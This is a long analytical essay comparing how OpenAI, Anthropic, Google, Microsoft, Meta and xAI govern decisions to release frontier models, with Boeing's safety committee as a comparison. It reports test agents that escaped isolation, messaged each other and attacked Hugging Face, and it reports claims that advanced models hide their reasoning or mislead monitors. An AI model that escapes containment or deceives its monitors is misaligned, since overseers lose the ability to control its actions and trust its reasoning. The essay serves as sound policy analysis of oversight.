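The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In June 2025, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many safety improvements but that the company needed to do more (OPB, 2025).

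Employees are also reporting more problems. Submissions to Speak Up, Boeing's confidential reporting channel, rose by more than 500 percent in the first two months of 2024 compared with the same months of 2023, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024). Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) reports a further 220 percent rise in yearly submissions. Boeing calls the first increase progress, which is plausible because it had been urging employees to come forward. But submissions can rise because people trust the channel more or because they see more problems. The surge also followed a frightening accident, more than four years after the board created its committee, so there is little reason to credit the committee.

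Boeing's board amended its aerospace safety committee's charter in December 2025. In 2021 the committee was responsible for "direct oversight" of the company's engineering and production. Under the *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025), the committee's main task is to review these subjects and, where appropriate, make recommendations to the board. That sounds weaker, although the committee reports to the full board under both versions and neither expressly lets it halt production.

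The new charter is stricter in other ways. At least twice a year, the committee must review the Speak Up process and the FAA's safety orders for Boeing planes. It must also offer private sessions to certain officers, including any vice president of quality or manufacturing. These officers are the most likely to know that workers keep misunderstanding an instruction, and they can now tell directors about it without the chief executive in the room.

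The committee also advises the compensation committee on the safety part of executives' performance reviews. Boeing has published another version of the charter in which the committee advises on the whole annual evaluation. Under both versions, directors who have spent their meeting on safety can influence executive pay, but the compensation committee still decides how much a poor safety record counts in a year when deliveries went well.

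## OpenAI's safety committee and the rule that it ignore profit

OpenAI's safety committee has an express power to stop a launch, which Boeing's safety committee lacks. OpenAI's directors also have a legal duty to ignore profit when they make safety decisions. The law that made American banks create risk committees requires neither such a power nor such a duty.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which can earn profits for stockholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors. It held 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, when the change took effect, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

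The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, both obtained commitments from OpenAI before agreeing not to object to its recapitalization. The commitments to California are in a memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same terms.

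### What OpenAI agreed to

On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. Under the memorandum, the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives the information that the directors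 regularly get, which should make it harder for executives to withhold information from the chair.

OpenAI's first version of the committee was much less independent. When OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, chief executive Sam Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. By that autumn Altman was no longer a member. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, The Decoder reported. OpenAI said then that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The 2025 memorandum describes the approval right as consistent with existing practice, so it may mostly have written that practice into a contract rather than added a new power.

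### How revenue can return as part of the mission

Under the duty to consider only the mission, directors can't count revenue as a gain, as they could under the usual trade-off rule. But the duty doesn't set a maximum risk, as a threshold rule would. Suppose a new model would bring in $40 million, its expected harm to the public is $20 million, and its expected benefit to the public is $15 million. A company that compared revenue with harm would release it. Directors who consider only the mission would compare the public benefit with the harm and hold the model back, even if the sales forecast doubled. If the expected public benefit were $30 million, they could release the model, however likely it was to cause the harm.

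Revenue can still affect the decision, because OpenAI needs money to pursue its mission. OpenAI says the reorganisation lets it raise the capital "needed to advance the mission". A director who sincerely believes that humanity is better off if OpenAI, rather than a less careful competitor, builds the most advanced AI could count the $40 million as a benefit to humanity and approve the launch without considering stockholders at all. The wording of the duty doesn't clearly prevent this.

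The Foundation also has money at stake. It will receive more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's plans to restructure, remains a critic, although it called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. The Foundation is a stockholder, so the duty seems to forbid directors from considering its gains. But it spends its money on charity, so a director could describe those gains, too, as serving the mission.

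### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, its published policy on testing its most capable models and deciding on their release, dates from April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a release decision goes through several groups:

1. Staff test whether the model has dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research, and compare the results with two thresholds, High and Critical.
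2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards the model needs.
3. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development. Excessive flattery, the fault in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, would not cross either threshold.

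The committee reviews last, after executives who are also responsible for revenue. The duty to ignore profit covers the company's directors and the committee's members, but the memorandum does not extend it to the Safety Advisory Group or to executives who aren't directors. These people can weigh a safeguard against its cost before the committee sees anything, unless the directors tell them not to.

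OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, AiNews reported when the framework came out. The argument for this is that a safeguard protects few people if anyone can get the same dangerous capability elsewhere. But a careless competitor could then lead OpenAI to lower its standards, and directors would have to decide whether matching that competitor served the mission or only the company.

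Accounts of the committee's authority differ. OpenAI's framework gives it "oversight" of decisions that the leadership makes. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, says the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. The memorandum supports the stronger description. OpenAI wrote the framework before the memorandum, and Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the framework doesn't reflect the split between the Foundation and the company, or the committee's agreed power to halt a release.

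OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, so the 2025 text is still the best public guide to who decides.

In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow such a framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework omits several promises in the older one, including the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If so, OpenAI could drop that step without violating the framework that the law enforces.

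### The decision on Astra

A model called Astra strained the process in the summer of 2026. Based on tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in the model, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28.

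On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that week, about four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but had not. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was therefore improvising Astra's safeguards, which included isolated testing environments and extra monitoring. OpenAI could reply that it is hard to design safeguards for a capability nobody has seen, and that it accepted a costly pause while it worked on them. Still, OpenAI set the threshold for Critical models in advance but did not work out the safeguards until it had a valuable model that needed them.

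### Nine of eleven directors

OpenAI has separated some parts of its safety decisions much more thoroughly than others:

| What an organisation can separate | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|
| Agenda | The committee deals only with safety and security |
| Members | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board |
| Criterion | Directors may consider only the mission on safety and security |
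| Power to stop | The committee can halt a release |

OpenAI says it shares directors between the boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and so that the mission and commercial success advance together. This is a reasonable argument for a joint forum, since directors who know the business are harder to mislead. But these directors must also review a revenue forecast in one meeting and disregard it in another. The memorandum requires annual training on their separate duties, though a director who already wants a launch to succeed may still find it hard to disregard the forecast.

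Not For Private Gain makes a similar objection. The Foundation controls the company mainly by choosing its directors, and that control means little if the people choosing are loyal to the company. Other investors also have some influence, because stockholders can remove a company director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten people on the Foundation's board in early September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, run banks that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that they joined both boards in July, as the company considered going public. The committee looks more independent than the board. Only one of its four members in 2024, D'Angelo, is on Not For Private Gain's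 list. He is included because he runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer.

The memorandum gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the American government on testing AI. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and can observe the company's board but cannot vote. *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by other critics, calls this the bare minimum that the memorandum required.

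It could matter more on the committee than on the board. If nobody else has joined or left since 2024, two of the committee's five members now have no seat on the company's board. Kolter would then have a possible ally, and having an ally made a difference in the Dutch experiment with board members.

Christiano, the new director, is also unlikely to approve of everything. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, and called these figures subjective. Christiano added that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

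### Two formal requests for delay

The best public evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he said, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that the committee had delayed a model on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said there had been no pushback.

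This is stronger evidence than a charter because Kolter was testifying under oath about what the committee had done. It also shows that a committee can slow a launch just by asking questions. At most of the hospitals and banks discussed earlier, nobody could say whether a separate committee had ever changed a scheduled date.

But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI made them safer in the meantime. Kolter also didn't say how many launches the committee had reviewed. If it reviewed ten major launches, it formally delayed one in five, and if it reviewed 40, one in 20. Even if the rate were known, it would be hard to interpret, as is the rarity of disagreement on banks' risk committees. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee or that its requests are easy to meet.

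### Who decided to resume testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the decisions that came before and after from OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages | A team noticed some of this in May but did not understand its significance |
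| June 27 | Incident responders linked suspicious activity to the tests | The responders advised that stopping the tests "was not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server | The company patched the server |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed | The company allowed the tests to continue after the repair |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | OpenAI had not yet realised that its models were responsible |
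| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its models' role | OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation |

The decisions of June 27 and July 7 mattered most, because stopping at either point might have prevented the attack. The responders made the first recommendation, but the chronology doesn't identify who approved the restart. The public also doesn't know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes. According to Сизов, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by the time Christiano was appointed.

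OpenAI explains the incident mainly as a failure of technical controls. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability fully, that the agents got around controls meant to isolate them, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI wants stronger monitoring, security and incident response across the industry. Not For Private Gain thinks the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and questions whether OpenAI considered only its mission when it let the tests go on.

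The dates support part of that criticism. By July 7 OpenAI knew that its agents had crashed a server, and it has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. But the chronology was written with hindsight, and the responders may have thought only about safety and misjudged the danger. The chronology doesn't show that anyone weighed the cost of stopping, so it can't establish that OpenAI broke the rule on ignoring profit.

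The incident exposes a weakness in relying on a power to halt releases. The committee's remit includes how OpenAI develops models, but the process involves the committee mainly when a model is ready for release. These agents did their damage during testing. The framework requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, but the tests had resumed a month before OpenAI first said that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. The committee had no scheduled decision at which to consider the June warning, so it would have considered the warning only if someone escalated it.

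Reports also conflict on whether OpenAI still has the team that would provide such warnings. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains. If the Financial Times is right, the committee may have the same problem as Silicon Valley Bank's committee, which for months had no full-time risk officer to brief it.

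OpenAI has since made changes that could reveal problems earlier. In September it disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. If the committee reviewed those documents, it would have a decision to make before the agents started work. They would also need to cover evaluations, since the July agents escaped during a test.

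California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court could find the safeguards inadequate without deciding whether the committee did its job. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and its directors to testify. The public learned of the committee's two formal delays only because Kolter had to answer questions at a trial.

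### What outsiders cannot see

The duty to ignore profit applies only to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as one. The memorandum includes everything the committee's members do in that role, so the duty covers any question that reaches the committee, but this doesn't settle who decides which questions go there. If a manager treats a crashed server as an engineering problem, the decision to restart the tests may never be treated as a safety decision, and the manager can weigh the cost of a delay like any other expense. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's tone or a military contract would count as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

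The contract that gives the committee its approval right and the September 2024 resolution that sets out its authority might answer this, but neither is public. The California Attorney General knows more than other outsiders because OpenAI must promptly provide the contract and make senior people available to meet the office every quarter. The office could therefore spot a narrow definition of safety that the public can't see.

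Outsiders also can't tell how much help the committee gets. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this doesn't prove that he discounts the committee. But if all the experts work for the company, the committee has to judge the company's safety from the company's own account. The memorandum offers a remedy by requiring the company to lend the Foundation the staff it reasonably needs and letting the Foundation's board decide if they disagree.

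In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, including the evaluator METR, work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They could tell the public whether a safeguard works, and their findings might give the committee information that doesn't come from executives. But the public could learn that a safeguard is weak without learning whether the committee had approved it.

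The memorandum also requires the company to publish, at least once a year, a report on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to define "safety and security", list the occasions when the committee delayed or halted a model, and explain what it knew before the July attack. OpenAI does not appear to have published that report by early December 2026, more than 13 months after it signed the memorandum.

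## Who decides on a release at other AI developers

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and the company's directors must ignore profit when they decide on safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has neither rule. Its chief executive makes the main decisions on catastrophic risk with one other official. Its directors have a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public.

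Many large AI developers have published a frontier safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. A framework shows who may decide on a release, but it doesn't record what they discussed. A company could follow its framework and discuss only sales forecasts at the release meeting without outsiders knowing.

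Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and still listed the July version as current on December 2. Google's framework dates from April 2026. The frameworks that Microsoft, Meta and xAI published in 2025 may no longer describe how those companies decide on releases.

| | Anthropic (2026) | Google (2026) | Microsoft (2025) | Meta (2025) | xAI (2025) |
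|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses risk? | Staff experts | Staff, with outside experts as needed | Staff, with outside experts as needed | Staff and outside experts | Staff, largely with benchmark tests |
| Who recommends? | The experts who draft the report | Staff, through a written safety case | Staff, through a written case for deployment | Reviewers from several teams | Unclear |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | A leadership team | Unclear |
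| Does the decider also answer for revenue? | The chief executive does | Depends on the body's members | Not necessarily | Probably | Unclear |
| Who can overrule? | The board, and in one case a trust | The parent company's board | The board | The board | The board |
| What does the company publish? | A Risk Report every three to six months, with reasons for going ahead | A safety report on the model | Evaluation results and a risk level | Model cards and research papers | Model cards |

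The row on overruling is of little use by itself, because almost any company's board can overrule its executives. It matters more whether the directors hear about a release in time to intervene and have a reason to do so.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first compares a model with set levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Google accepts the risk of a model that reaches none of them. If a model reaches one of the more serious levels, called Critical Capability Levels, staff write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. A corporate governance body must approve that case before a general release, according to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises such policies. For low-risk uses, such as access for a few trusted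 testers, what Google calls the "appropriate governance function" can skip the full capability assessment.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter critique, calls the new section on governance thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Even so, on September 30 Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The governance body may have insisted on this, or the managers responsible for the product may have proposed it themselves, since the framework allows for either.

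The following month, Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a long account of the model's risks that covers the safeguards, an assessment of each threat and tests by outside organisations. Readers can use a report like this to check the evidence for a decision, but they would need meeting minutes to learn whether anyone had argued against it.

In September 2026, Google was also due to move about 90 specialists who evaluate Gemini's dangers, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, out of Google DeepMind, the research division that builds the models. They would join the unit that handles public policy and government relations, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article on a Russian technology site. The move would separate the assessors from the researchers whose work they judge. But a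 policy unit has its own interest in how Google looks to regulators, and distance from the researchers could make it harder for the assessors to learn about a problem early, as Adams and colleagues' research on outside directors suggests.

Microsoft's 2025 framework separates the recommendation from the decision. Staff prepare a case that a model's risk is low or medium after safeguards and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, then approve or reject it. Selling the product isn't these executives' main job, but they could delegate the decision to someone whose main job is selling it.

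Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta's leaders had also decided on teenagers' default privacy, siding with the growth team against five others. The framework left a similar group in charge but included a threshold rule. Meta would not release a model that gave someone significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and it would stop developing one that made such an attack uniquely possible, unless it could reduce the risk.

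xAI's 2025 framework went furthest in using numbers. To be fit for release, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons, and lie less than half the time on a particular test of honesty. These are clear threshold rules, and a growth forecast can't change them. But the second limit would allow a model that lied in 49 percent of the test's cases, so a threshold can be firm and still demand very little. xAI also planned to name a person responsible for each main type of risk.

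### The two officials who decide at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is unusually specific about who does what. It covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or an AI system that sabotages attempts to control it. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its released models and on its riskiest internal ones. The report goes through these steps:

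1. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or release.
4. They send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

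The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions on developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts and makes sure the safety work has enough resources. The job is broader than that of a bank's chief risk officer, who reports on risk but may have no part in approving a product. However, the policy does not bar the officer from also running research or a product, and it has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

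The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is responsible for both revenue and safety. He therefore has to weigh the same two things as a joint forum, but without colleagues who are each responsible for one of them. One advantage is that he can act immediately if he is persuaded of a danger. But if he isn't persuaded, it is mostly up to the officer to check him, because the directors hear about a decision only after the two have made it.

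Staff have some ways to bypass both officials. Anthropic must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Anyone who thinks the company has broken the policy can complain anonymously to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one director must be able to receive it. The board gets a quarterly summary of these complaints and prompt notice of any that are both substantiated and serious. These rules would have helped at Blue Bell, where the people running the plants chose what the directors heard. But they cover only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks a lawful, properly approved release is reckless has no guaranteed route to the board.

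Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the danger from misaligned models alone. It also describes the review that a model goes through before staff can use it. A review that early might have caught the danger from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, if it had covered testing as well as use.

### What the board and the trust can stop

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic. It elects a majority of the board's directors and can remove them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees object to a release, they can usually only advise against it or replace directors and hope the new ones intervene, by which time the launch could be over.

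The one exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. In that case, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trustees then have almost as much power as OpenAI's committee, and they have fewer ties to the business than the OpenAI directors who sit on both boards.

This safeguard depends on someone recognising that the exception applies. The policy requires approval when the argument about competitors plays "a major role" in the decision, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. If the officer believed that the other reasons were strong enough, the final decision could stay with the chief executive. The rule also applies to Risk Reports rather than to each release. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly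 more capable model between reports, but the policy doesn't specify whether the board and trust would have to approve that as well.

The trust can also lose its majority if it leaves a seat empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats in October 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares. One of the four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, including Amodei. The chief executive could break a tie. In the S-1, Anthropic promises the trust a majority of the authorised seats, which may not be a majority of the sitting directors.

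Amodei and the six other founders also hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The arrangement protects Anthropic much more from outside investors who want faster growth than from founders who want it.

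### Letting benefits and competitors count

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were much closer to a threshold rule. They committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a trade-off rule, under which a Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

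The policy describes these as benefits to the world, so it doesn't call for the chief executive to count revenue. But when Anthropic relies on a comparison with competitors, the benefits it discusses can include those of advancing AI capabilities and its own ability to influence safety research and policy. Staying at the frontier is expensive, so revenue can still count as a means to the mission, as it can at OpenAI. Anthropic's policy also doesn't forbid directors from considering stockholders directly.

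Anthropic says it made the change because one company can't control the total danger. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

A hypothetical example shows the strength and weakness of this argument. Suppose five companies have models that could help with an attack. Releasing the first creates a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and each further release adds only 0.1 points, because an attacker who already has one model gains little from another. With all five released, the risk is 1.4 percent. If one company withdraws its model, it loses its customers and the risk falls only to 1.3 percent. Now suppose each company has promised to add no more than 0.5 points. Each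 can truthfully say its model adds 0.1, so all five keep their promise and the risk stays at 1.4 percent. If each had applied the limit to its model as though it were the only one, none would have released anything.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says in its policy that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to judge every developer's safety. It has also promised to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that this lets Anthropic signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. The public might not get that warning until the model is released.

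The policy does require a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and clearly leads its competitors, it must wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses that lead. If all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them before going on. Neither requirement applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may usually be in a situation that neither rule covers. Under the policy, Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

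Anthropic may already be near the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than current ones. The previous day, it had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. The difference matters because Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed it but no single model has, Anthropic could argue that the requirement doesn't yet apply.

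Google's staff may also consider what other public models can do, and how well protected they are, when judging whether a dangerous capability is acceptable in a released model. Google's framework gives the example that if a rival model is just as capable but has few safeguards, Google's release probably adds little risk. Google may also accept weaker protection against theft if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) outweigh the risks. Its explanation, similar to Anthropic's, is that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

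Neither Microsoft nor Meta ruled out such comparisons in 2025. Microsoft's test explicitly weighed benefits against remaining risk. Meta asked how far a model would enable an attack beyond what existing tools made possible. It also argued that considering benefits as well as risks would let society keep more of the good that AI can do. That argument is similar to the case for a joint forum in a hospital, where refusing a useful tool can also hurt patients. Meta's argument is weaker if the people who benefit aren't the ones who would be harmed.

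### What European and Californian law require

European law comes closer than American law to requiring a separate safety role. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to allocate four responsibilities, and describes an arrangement that counts as enough:

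| Responsibility | Who can hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Managing the risks themselves | Executives who run activities such as research and product development |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
| Checking that it is adequate | An internal auditor or similar official, or an outside assessor |

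A developer can choose a different arrangement if it suits the company and still covers the four responsibilities. Even under the arrangement in the table, the board committee could be an ordinary audit committee that spends most of its time on the accounts, as Boeing's did before 2019. The code therefore doesn't require a separate forum for safety, though it does favour having an executive who watches the risk without being responsible for the product. But the code gives that executive no veto, and a chief risk officer whom nobody has to obey can be as ineffective as Silicon Valley Bank's risk department.

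Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53, also passed in 2025, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance and how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Before a release, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and pass those reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter.

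SB 53 doesn't require a separate body either, and it lets each company choose who decides on a release and by what criterion. A developer could comply by announcing that its head of sales approves every release. Customers and legislators would at least know this and could object. But they wouldn't know whether the company's actual discussions matched its published process unless an employee spoke up or a case got to court.

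Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If Anthropic broke the policy's rule that the board and trust must approve certain reports, it would therefore not necessarily be breaking California law.

### The dispute over the strongest models

In November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI made public their doubts about who should decide on a release. Many no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. These people said the models were hard or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop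 training new models.

The problem also affects the evidence behind the decision. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. A release committee could then see good test results for a dangerous model, much as OpenAI's managers did for an overly flattering one in April 2025, but with far more at stake.

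Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the dangers were. These fears are about future choices and aren't evidence that executives have already done so. The sources were anonymous, and alarmed people have more reason than others to call a reporter. But they work where the decisions are made, and they could see things that aren't written in any charter.

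OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some staff at both companies had discussed keeping the strongest models internal. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The point about internal models is a good one for any forum that meets only to approve releases. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making this the core of Anthropic's business plan. Executives who keep a model internal may be giving up some sales now to get ahead in research, so the choice isn't simply between safety and money.

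Six days later, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had also delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" given how close competitors were.

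These decisions count against the simplest version of the employees' fear, because a chief executive who answers for revenue held products back in a close race. Amodei announced them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), less than two weeks after Anthropic went public, when new investors were watching its growth. He wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But a public delay can also help a company's reputation, and Amodei argues in the same essay that responsible practices attract staff and sometimes customers. Outsiders cannot tell whether the board or the trust asked for the delay, or whether employees had wanted a longer one.

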